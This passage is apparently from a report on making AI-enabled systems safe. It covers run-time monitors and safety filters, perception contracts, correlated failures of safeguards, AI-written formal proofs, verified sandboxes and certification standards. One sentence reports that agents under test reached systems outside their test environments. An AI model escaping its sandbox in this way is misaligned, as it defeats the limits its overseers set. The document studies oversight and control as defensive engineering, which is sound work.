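Most useful models are too large to prove correct, and testing can't rule out their rare failures. Verifiers can prove a small neural controller safe before anyone uses it, as in the benchmarks of Sasaki and colleagues. With larger models, engineers usually accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and put a simpler, verified component in charge of safety, which they call run-time assurance.

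Safety systems that take over from a failing controller are older than learned controllers, and they work for people too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The calculation didn't depend on why the pilot had stopped flying, and it would have been the same if a neural network had failed instead.

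### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes as 20 years old. It has an advanced controller that nobody has verified, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

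1. The advanced controller, which can be a learned model, proposes a command.
2. The monitor measures the state of the machine and works out whether the safe controller could still prevent an accident if the machine followed this command until the next check.
3. If so, the monitor lets the command through. If not, the safe controller takes over.
4. The monitor returns control once the machine meets a release condition, such as having come to a stop.

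Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the safe controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as fundamental to the design that the safe controller can be far less capable than the advanced one. A car's safe controller may do nothing except brake. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the advanced controller. That removes much of the difficulty with retraining, although a model that keeps triggering the safe controller would still be useless.

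*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the design on a small rover with a top speed of about 3 metres per second. A neural network steered the rover along a corridor while a monitor measured the distance to obstacles with lidar, a laser sensor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second. If the rover got very close, the controller stopped it until a person released it. The network ran in a separate part of the computer, so a crash or an intrusion there could not disable the monitor.

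When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The safe controller reduced the commands near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision. But the researchers set the limits by experiment rather than by proof. They kept the side limits small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide.

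### Working out the switching point

The second step is the difficult one because the monitor has to switch to the safe controller while the system is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines recoverable states as those from which the safe controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is not in a recoverable state, even though it has not hit anything yet, because no controller can prevent the crash.

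Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at v = 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the safe controller brakes at b = 6 m/s². Braking alone takes v²/(2b) = 33.3 metres. Let τ = 0.3 seconds be the longest time that can pass between one check and the moment the brakes act after the next. The car covers another 6 metres in that time, and more if the advanced controller is accelerating. If it can accelerate at up to a = 3 m/s², the monitor has to switch at a distance of

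d = vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b) = 6 + 0.1 + 36.4 = 42.5 metres.

The switching distance depends heavily on the braking deceleration b. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the monitor would have to switch at 78.9 metres. If it still switched at 42.5 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at 53 km/h, even with every component working as designed. Engineers therefore use the weakest braking in the operational design domain, which makes the car brake earlier than necessary on a dry road.

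Few machines have a formula this simple. Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, but for complicated machines this is often impractical or yields a region much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the system can simulate the escape manoeuvre at every check during operation and switch to it just before it would no longer work. Auto GCAS does this with its roll and pull-up. This method takes more computing during operation, and its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

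If the monitor returned control to the advanced controller as soon as the car was back above the switching distance for its speed, that controller could accelerate and trigger the brakes again moments later. This rapid switching wears out parts and alarms passengers. A latched monitor avoids it by keeping the safe controller in control until a separate release condition is met, such as the car coming to a stop.

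### Safety filters

A safety filter corrects the command gradually instead of replacing it. Many filters use a barrier function, a number h that is zero or more in every recoverable state and negative elsewhere. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. This lets h shrink, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0) exp(−γt), so h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

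For the car, ignoring reaction time, h = d − v²/(2b) is the distance left over after a full stop. If u is the car's acceleration, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u. The condition then becomes

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

With γ = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the car may accelerate at up to 4 m/s² when it is 100 metres away and 1 m/s² at 80 metres. It must brake at a minimum of 2 m/s² at 60 metres, 5 m/s² at 40 metres, and the full 6 m/s² at 33.3 metres. The filter never requires more than full braking, because h is never negative. If the advanced controller's command satisfies the limit, the filter does not change it.

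Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, simulates a level 180-degree turn and computes the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then sends the aircraft a mixture of the pilot's command and the turn,

(1 − λ) × pilot + λ × turn, where λ = exp(−βh) for h ≥ 0,

so the turn takes over completely as h reaches zero. The constant β sets how early the mixing begins.

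In September 2024 the system flew 14 test points in five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force (acceleration in multiples of gravity). The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside its permitted airspace. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because it did not respond exactly as the filter's model predicted. The mathematical guarantee covers only that model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

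These flights are strong evidence that a filter can restrain an uncooperative pilot on a fast, full-sized aircraft, but weaker evidence about learned controllers, because a person supplied all the commands. Singletary runs a company that develops such filters, so flights by an independent group would be valuable.

Researchers disagree about whether to use filters or switching. Hobbs and colleagues recommend barrier functions to avoid abrupt switching, whereas *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) criticizes filters for rapid back-and-forth corrections and prefers Simplex for small computers. Gradual mixing does not guarantee a smooth ride, since the F-16 bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

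### Perception contracts

All these calculations require accurate values for distance and speed. If those values come from a camera and a neural network, the monitor relies on the kind of component it is supposed to guard against. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois (a different Mitra from the one in the chip study) addresses this with perception contracts, which specify how large the errors in the network's estimates may be.

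Suppose the contract requires the estimated distance to be always within 10% of the true distance. When the network estimates 60 metres, the obstacle could be anywhere from 54.5 to 66.7 metres away, so a conservative controller uses 54.5. The monitor in the braking example would have to switch at an estimated 46.8 metres instead of 42.5.

In general, let R be a set of safe states, x the true state, and M(x) the band of estimates that the contract allows in that state. A perception contract has to meet two conditions:

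- Conformance: for every x in R and every light and weather condition covered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every x in R, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, the next state is also in R.

If both correctness and conformance hold, a system that starts in R never leaves it. Engineers can prove correctness with ordinary control theory because that condition doesn't involve the network. They can only measure conformance, so the proof that the system stays in R depends on that measurement.

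In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to an aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, at 10 metres per second. Their program collects pictures under different conditions and fits a band that contains a chosen share of the network's position estimates. It then uses CROWN, a bounding method from network verification, to check that the aircraft converges to within 3.6 metres of its planned path. If the check fails, the program removes some conditions and tries again. It produces a contract and a calculated operational design domain, which is the range of light, sun angle or snow in which the proof applies.

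The guarantee that estimates fall inside the band is only statistical. It takes ln(1,000)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 34,500, pictures to establish with 99.9% confidence that the true share of estimates inside the band is at most one percentage point below the measured share. Strictly, these should be fresh pictures, but the published algorithm checks the band on the same pictures it used to fit the band. If the true share is 99%, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce about 23 estimates outside the band during one 230-second landing, and the proof does not cover what happens after those.

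*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a program that uses the band during operation to work out which true states could have produced the current estimate, then passes the riskiest one to the controller. The researchers tested it on simulated cars that follow another car by camera, in 45 scenarios where the original system had become unsafe. The correction kept the cars safe in 33 of them, and average completion time rose by only 2.8%. The researchers attribute the 12 failures to the band, which they had estimated with another neural network and which did not always contain the true state.

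Both groups of tests used simulated, rendered or Google Earth pictures. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing drones on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try it on an experimental airplane that year. Results from real flights would show whether a band measured on rendered runways still holds when lenses are dirty or the weather is unusual.

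### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A contract applies only under the conditions it covers, so the system also has to detect when those conditions no longer hold. The simplest detector flags a picture as unfamiliar when the network's confidence is low, meaning that it assigns a low probability even to the most likely class.

Researchers usually set the threshold so that a detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar pictures, and count the unfamiliar ones it misses. In 2018 Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant reported that the simple detector missed 34.7% in one test with small pictures, while their method, ODIN, missed 4.3%. Detection proved harder with larger pictures and more classes. In 2021 Yiyou Sun, Chuan Guo and Yixuan Li tested a network trained on ImageNet against four collections of unfamiliar pictures. The simple detector missed 67% on average, and their method, ReAct, missed 31%. Later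 methods have improved on these figures, but unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones are still hard to detect. According to the National Academies committee, a detector can work only if the network has learned features that make new objects look different from known ones.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is also far too high for many uses. Suppose the level crossing handles 100 trains a day and one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. The detector would needlessly stop five trains a day. With a miss rate of 31%, it would raise about 725 false alarms for every correct one, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. Lowering the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar scenes.

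One pilot told the developers of Auto GCAS that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off and lose its protection. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots had dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these results, the developers concluded that the system would not annoy pilots if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. The priorities are reversed for lift doors, because reopening unnecessarily delays the lift by only a few seconds, while failing to detect a person can cause an injury.

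### Layers that fail together

Engineers often use several imperfect safeguards in sequence. Suppose a range check and then a pharmacist screen the doses read by the hospital's model before they reach patients, and each catches 90% of harmful misreadings when tested separately. If their misses are independent, only 10% × 10% = 1% get past both. As in the earlier calculation, the model can then make one harmful misreading in 10,000 orders. Supporting a claim that it meets that rate takes about 30,000 error-free test orders.

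But the misses may not be independent. Both safeguards can easily catch a dose of 50 mg misread as 500 mg, but both may miss one misread as 25 mg because 25 mg is a plausible dose. If 10% of harmful misreadings produce plausible doses, and both safeguards miss all of these and catch everything else, each still catches 90% when tested separately, but together they let through 10% instead of 1%. A harmful misreading then reaches a patient once in every 100,000 orders, ten times the hospital's limit of one in a million. At 2,000 orders a day, that is one every 50 days instead of every 500.

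Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they have a simple way to estimate its effect on hardware. They assume that a fraction β of each unit's failures disables the other unit as well. If each of two units fails with probability q, both fail with a probability of about

βq + (1 − β)²q².

For q = 0.001 and β = 10%, the chance that both units fail is about one in 10,000, compared with one in a million for independent units. Identical software can push β close to 100%. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight because its main and backup guidance computers, which ran the same program, failed on the same number less than a tenth of a second apart. The rover has a smaller version of this weakness. Its monitor doesn't use the camera, but it shares a lidar with the neural network, so a lidar fault could cause errors in both.

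A second language model can check the first one's output, but it may miss errors because models often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models and found that, on one benchmark, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, random wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Errors in the benchmarks may explain some of this, since models that agree on the right answer are both marked wrong if the answer key is mistaken. Still, the results add to the evidence from Knight and Leveson's earlier experiment that separately built programs do not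 fail independently.

If a second model repeats three of every ten misreadings the first one makes, it removes at most 70% of those errors, however rarely it is wrong overall. The hospital would probably gain more from a safeguard that uses different information. For example, the doctor who wrote the note could confirm the completed order, since the doctor knows the intended dose. To measure how often its safeguards fail together, the hospital could plant plausible wrong doses in test orders and count how many get past every safeguard.

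### Safe states and checkable boundaries

Run-time assurance needs a state that is known to be safe and a boundary that a simple program can check. A collision avoider has both, because a car can stop, an airplane can climb or circle, and sensors can measure the distance to an obstacle. Even then, the safe action depends on the situation. Auto GCAS must not pull up during a landing or while the aircraft is refuelling in the air, so its designers had to list such exceptions.

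An open-ended assistant often has neither a safe way to stop nor a boundary that a program can check. Refusing to fill in a medication order can delay treatment, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave both copies unusable. The boundary is even harder to provide. A program can check "never transfer more than 100 dollars without approval", but nobody can write "never mislead a customer" as a formula. Developers can train a second model to judge such cases, but it will also miss some violations and raise false alarms, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it supervises.

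Engineers can limit what an agent does even if they can't define what it should say. They can restrict which files it reads, which other computers it contacts and how much it spends, and require a person to approve any action that can't be undone. These limits protect only against harms that someone anticipated, and only if they work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached systems outside their test environments. Engineers therefore need to verify the limits too. They have better tools for this than for verifying the model, because the limits are enforced mostly by ordinary software with a written requirement.

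## Proving the output and the surrounding software instead of the model

Engineers have long been able to prove ordinary software correct, including software that restricts what an AI agent can do, but few had the time or money to do it. Language models can now do much of the work. Nobody can prove the models themselves reliable, but the approach still works because a proof is much easier to check than to find.

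Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, no matter who found the factors or how. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq let engineers separate finding from checking in the same way for programs. A person states what a program must do, and a model proposes the program and a proof that it does this. The proof assistant's core, called the kernel, then checks every step of the proof against a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel is small enough for people to review it and write independent versions.

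When a checker tests each proof, a model's mistakes mostly waste computing time. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof. But a search that continues until something passes will also tend to find any flaw in the checker or the stated requirement.

### One function, from specification to proof

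Suppose the hospital wants a small function that limits a dose before it reaches an infusion pump. In Lean, the function and a proof about it could look like this:

```
def cap (dose limit : Nat) : Nat :=
  if dose ≤ limit then dose else limit

theorem cap_le (dose limit : Nat) : cap dose limit ≤ limit := by
  unfold cap
  split
  · assumption
  · exact Nat.le_refl limit
```

The first two lines define the function. The line that starts with "theorem" is the specification, which requires the result never to exceed the limit, for any two whole numbers. The rest is the proof. "Unfold" replaces "cap" with its definition, and "split" separates the two cases. In the first case, the dose is at most the limit and the function returns the dose, so the claim is the same as the assumption. In the second, the function returns the limit, which cannot exceed itself. Lean turns these commands into a detailed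 proof, which the kernel checks.

If the model had swapped the two results and written "then limit else dose", the second case would require proving that the dose is at most the limit when it is known to be larger. No such proof exists, because the function would return 500 for a dose of 500 and a limit of 100. Lean would report the failed step, and the model could try again.

But a function that always returns 0 also meets this specification. The hospital needs a second theorem, that the function returns the dose unchanged if it is within the limit. No theorem can determine whether the pump should quietly give 100 mg when the order says 500 mg, or stop and alert a pharmacist. The proof is also about whole numbers, so code it doesn't cover must first convert 0.5 milligrams to 500 micrograms.

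### From benchmarks to whole libraries

Proofs of real programs are far longer than this one. Donaldson reports that the seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 lines of proof per line of code. Adding one feature later took about a person-year of proof work. CompCert, a verified compiler, needed more than five lines of proof per line of program.

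In early 2025, language models were still poor at writing formally verified code. Zhe Ye and colleagues tested them on VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, but a valid proof for only 3.6%. The specification errors are more worrying than the failed proofs, because Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof but can't detect a wrong specification.

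In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a larger benchmark of 12,504 specifications, for which a model has to write both the program and its proof. Available models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the Rust language) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to write more of it. The tasks also differ between languages, so the languages alone don't explain the gap. Donaldson reports that renaming a variable can break a proof that relies on an automatic solver, and that Amazon Web Services found this a hindrance to using Dafny.

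These scores are now old. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account of one coding agent, reports that it could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. Donaldson noticed a sharp improvement with the models of late 2025. In August 2026, Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

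In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean that he and Claude had written as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that the Lean Focused Research Organisation and the Mathlib Initiative reviewed the code and were confident that the proof is correct. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said he did not yet understand the proof, but thought it very likely that a proof that passes the computer's check would satisfy him too.

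Mathematics suits this method unusually well because the claim takes a few lines at most to state and experts agree on what it means. The closest comparison for software is a 2026 project by Anthropic and Theorem, a software-verification company. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not fail under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs. These figures are Anthropic's, as reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

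The project also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers would be unlikely to trigger it because they usually keep inputs small in order to try more of them. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists some of the other properties covered, such as whether decoding an encoded file returns the original and whether a program matches a reference version. These properties cover much more than whether a program crashes, but they are still only the ones chosen for checking, and Anthropic itself stresses that verified software is not free of bugs.

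### What a proof of software takes for granted

A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project to formalise a cryptography paper. The team spent one to two times as long on this as on writing the paper, compared with the usual ten times. Most of that time went into the statements and definitions, which they revised over dozens of rounds. For a full cryptographic protocol, a person may have to read a thousand lines of Lean to confirm that the theorem is the right one.

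The proof also relies on a description of the hardware. For RISC-V, a family of processors with an openly published design, the standard description is a formal model written in the Sail language. A recent proof of xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code, exposed one bug in that model and one in the tool that translates it into Lean, along with 11 in xv6 itself.

Engineers can prove that a processor design matches the model. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes how researchers at Oxford and Cambridge did this for CHERIoT-Ibex, a small RISC-V processor from Microsoft. Their proof shows that, for any stream of instructions of any length, the design performs the same memory operations as the model. The proof covers only the design, so it doesn't rule out manufacturing defects in the chip.

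A further gap lies between the program in the proof and the program that runs. If engineers prove source code correct, a faulty compiler can still turn it into a faulty binary, the file of machine instructions that the processor runs. There are several ways to deal with this:

- Amazon's access-control language Cedar has a verified version in Lean and a separate production version in Rust. Engineers test whether the two agree, so the link between them is only as good as the tests.
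- SampCert, a library that adds random noise to data to protect privacy, uses a special translator instead of the Lean compiler. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, notes that users therefore have to trust the translator. Amazon runs the translated code in one of its services.
- Anthropic and Theorem wrote their proofs about the compiled RISC-V instructions themselves, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. But the proofs cover only programs with a single thread and no external libraries loaded at run time, in a simplified model of Linux. Most servers use other processors, and a proof about RISC-V instructions doesn't apply to the binary that a server with an Intel chip would run.

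The Ethereum Foundation has published a list of such assumptions for the verification of SP1, Succinct's system for proving that a program ran correctly. The list includes the hardware model, the translation tools, the theorem statements and any axioms the proof adds. A reviewer has to check the axioms because a proof that assumes its conclusion would pass.

Finally, the proof assistant can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof, short enough for a screenshot, that Lean marks as checked. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A person would distrust a one-screen proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but might not notice the same trick in a million lines. Checking important proofs with a second, independently written kernel would reduce this risk.

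### A bug in a verified program

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library that compresses files. Ten AI agents wrote and proved it without human help. One of its main theorems is that for any data under 1 gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. On its own, this theorem is weaker than it looks, since a "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover decompressing a file that the library didn't produce, such as one from an attacker.

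In April 2026, a programmer removed the theorems and documentation from a copy of the code, so that nothing would suggest it was verified, and had a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran 105,823,818 fuzz tests over about 19 hours and found two faults, which are described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for its own records. A 64-bit computer represents whole numbers only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and larger results wrap around, starting again from zero. The agent built a 156-byte ZIP file with a stated content size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Adding 24 gives 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes, then read far more than that from the file and overwrote whatever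 came next in memory. Attackers often use such faults to take over a program.

The other fault was in lean-zip's code for reading archive headers, which had no theorems about it. A file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program request too much memory and crash. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. A 2011 study of CompCert similarly found bugs in the unverified front end and none in the verified optimisation steps. Proofs seem to work very well for the code they cover, so attackers are more likely to find faults in the unverified code around it.

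### Verifying the systems that run AI

A company that runs a large model also runs a lot of conventional software. This software stores the parameters, divides the work among GPUs, separates one customer's data from another's, and confines agents to a sandbox, a closed environment they are not supposed to leave. Verifying it could stop a thief from copying the model or an agent from escaping through a bug, but it wouldn't improve the model's answers.

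Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) reports that researchers have studied whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a data centre design that relies partly on these methods. The design divides the centre into isolated parts, connects some of them with one-way data links, and uses formally verified protocols between the parts. RAND considers this possible with existing technology. But the software has to stay fixed, connections are limited, and few people may enter, so the report recommends the design mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Verification takes much less work when software stays fixed, as the person-year spent on one new seL4 feature shows, but most AI companies change their software constantly.

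Researchers have started verifying parts of the surrounding software. Donaldson's Keystone project, a collaboration between Imperial College London and EPFL, aims to build verified software for serving language models. Theorem and Anthropic proved that a sandbox built on xv6 keeps programs isolated from each other. Operators of AI agents need this kind of isolation, but xv6 is a teaching system, and most operators use Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code.

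Cryptography can also prove which model produced an answer. A provider might secretly switch to a cheaper model, and an outside evaluator can't tell whether the model it tested is the one customers get. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds.

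Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating the reply normally. If an auditor requested proofs for one reply in 1,000, this would add about 7% to the provider's computing. The proof shows where an answer came from but gives no evidence that the answer is right. FlashProve also has the gap between proof and program described above. Its developers proved the protocol sound in Lean, but don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

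### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

In 2024, David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this approach from software to the effects of AI on the world. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
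- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

At the level crossing, an AI could plan when to close the barriers. The world model would contain the trains' possible speeds and the barriers' closing time. The specification might require the barriers to be down 20 seconds before any train arrives, with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. A "gatekeeper" would check the proof for each plan and pass on only the plans whose proofs are valid. The gatekeeper resembles the monitor in a Simplex design, except that the AI has to supply evidence for its plan.

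The guarantee depends on the world model. Whatever the specification forbids,

Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(harm, if the world model is adequate) + Pr(the world model is inadequate).

If the proof limits the first term to one in a billion but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, such as ice on the rails, the total can be as high as about 1%. Improving the proof does not reduce the second term. Engineers have to estimate that term from tests and experience, so the limits of testing apply again.

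The central criticism in Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that proofs are about symbols, and nobody has models of the physical world complete enough to turn them into strong guarantees about it. He thinks engineers may get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, but not for the harms people worry about most. Proving that a new molecule can't hurt anyone, for example, would require a mathematical model of the human body and accurate measurements to put into it.

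Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, whose 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems* was one of Dickson's targets, answer that engineers can avoid modelling everything by designing machines for which a simple model is enough, then proving limits on what those machines do. A chip could stop working unless it keeps receiving signed permission. A DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a valid signature, and the proof would cover the signature check without having to model any biology. Omohundro and Tegmark also expect AI to find proofs that people could not.

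The reply is a good argument for verified controls on dangerous equipment, but it leaves most of Dickson's objection about human harm unanswered. Collision avoidance and car-following controllers show that proofs with simple physical models can be useful, and digital chips work because engineers designed them to behave like simple logic. But the synthesiser's proof doesn't show that the approved sequences are harmless. Someone has to decide that by other means, and someone else could build a synthesiser without the check.

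Dickson also doubted that AI would help much with formal proofs before superintelligent systems exist. The mathematics and software projects of 2026 have contradicted that forecast. But proving theorems faster doesn't help when nobody can state the theorem, and those projects haven't produced better models of people or ecosystems.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic considers verification an important part of a wider set of measures but warns against claiming too much for it. He is also sceptical of relying on AI that only answers questions, because anyone can turn it into an agent by adding a loop that carries out its answers. A gatekeeper has the same weakness if people can run the model without it.

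### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple designed the largest test of the proposal, Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

The revised plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, drops part of this. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors and now the programme's director, gives two reasons. AI has advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning models to tools for modelling and proof, and cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

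The first application is cybersecurity. Ammann points to an earlier American military programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The approach didn't spread because proofs were too expensive, but AI could lower their cost. ARIA also wants databases that accept a new fact only with a valid proof, and methods for many AI agents to work on the same proof at once.

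Proving the output and the surrounding software is a sensible retreat to the area where proofs have the best record. In software, engineers know the rules of the system they model, and a wrong proof is easy to reject. The newsletter *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* made a similar change in late 2025, when it dropped its name and turned to AI security. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) explains that the newsletter's writer saw more value in easier, less controversial work that nobody would otherwise do.

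Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another part is about how a regulator could know that a company's proof applies to the system the company actually runs. The programme ends in late 2027. Its possible later applications include power grids, medical devices and industrial controls, and a proof about any of these would again need an adequate model of the physical world.

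## Certification: from standards for one component to safety cases for general models

Certification means that a certifier has judged the evidence good enough for one version of a system under stated operating conditions. It doesn't mean that the system will never fail. Certifiers can reach this judgment in two ways. In process-based certification, the developer completes a prescribed list of activities, such as reviewing every requirement and testing every branch of the code, and the certifier checks the records. In goal-based certification, the authority sets a safety goal, and the developer argues that the system meets it, using whatever evidence suits the system.

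A prescribed process is easier to check than a safety goal, and two inspectors will usually agree on whether a developer has followed it. But its steps reflect the technology its writers knew. A safety goal still applies when the technology changes, but reviewers have to judge a new argument each time, and a skilled writer can make weak evidence look convincing.

Aviation authorities combine standards with safety arguments made by developers. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that in November 2026 the FAA accepted an industry specification as one way to comply with 65 sections of its rules for small airplanes. Manufacturers may follow the specification or propose another method for the FAA to approve. The FAA similarly accepts DO-178C, an industry standard for software. Developers who follow it don't have to devise their own argument, but developers of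 neural networks can't follow it as written.

### What DO-178C requires

The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published DO-178C in 2011. Engineers assign each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, and the level determines how many objectives the software must meet. The last column of the table shows which levels the first version of a planned standard for learned models will cover.

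| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage | Planned standard for learned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statements, decisions and each condition | Excluded |
| B | Hazardous: a few people may die | 69 | Statements and decisions | Excluded |
| C | Major: smaller safety margins, more work for the crew | 62 | Statements | Included |
| D | Minor | 26 | None | Included |

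At levels A to C, the developer must write low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. The code must trace to these requirements, and tests must cover them. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, engineers can write the high-level requirement "find the runway", but no low-level requirement accounts for the value of a particular parameter, such as 0.37.

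The program that runs the network is easier to certify, because it mostly multiplies matrices and engineers can specify, trace and test that code in the usual way. But how well the network works depends entirely on its parameters. Although DO-178C lets developers keep such values in a separate file, they still have to show that the values are correct, and for that they need a requirement to compare them with.

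SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis that an industry committee completed in 2021, explains why developers can't rely on the existing standards for AI. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the aerospace company Collins, Cofer (2023) says the main unanswered question is how to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. Structural coverage can't show this for a neural network.

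Cofer suggested starting with level D, the least demanding level of the old standard, DO-178C. Level D treats software largely as a black box, so engineers only have to test it against its high-level requirements. For a learned model, they could add a description of its operational design domain, its data sets and its basic architecture.

### Learning assurance

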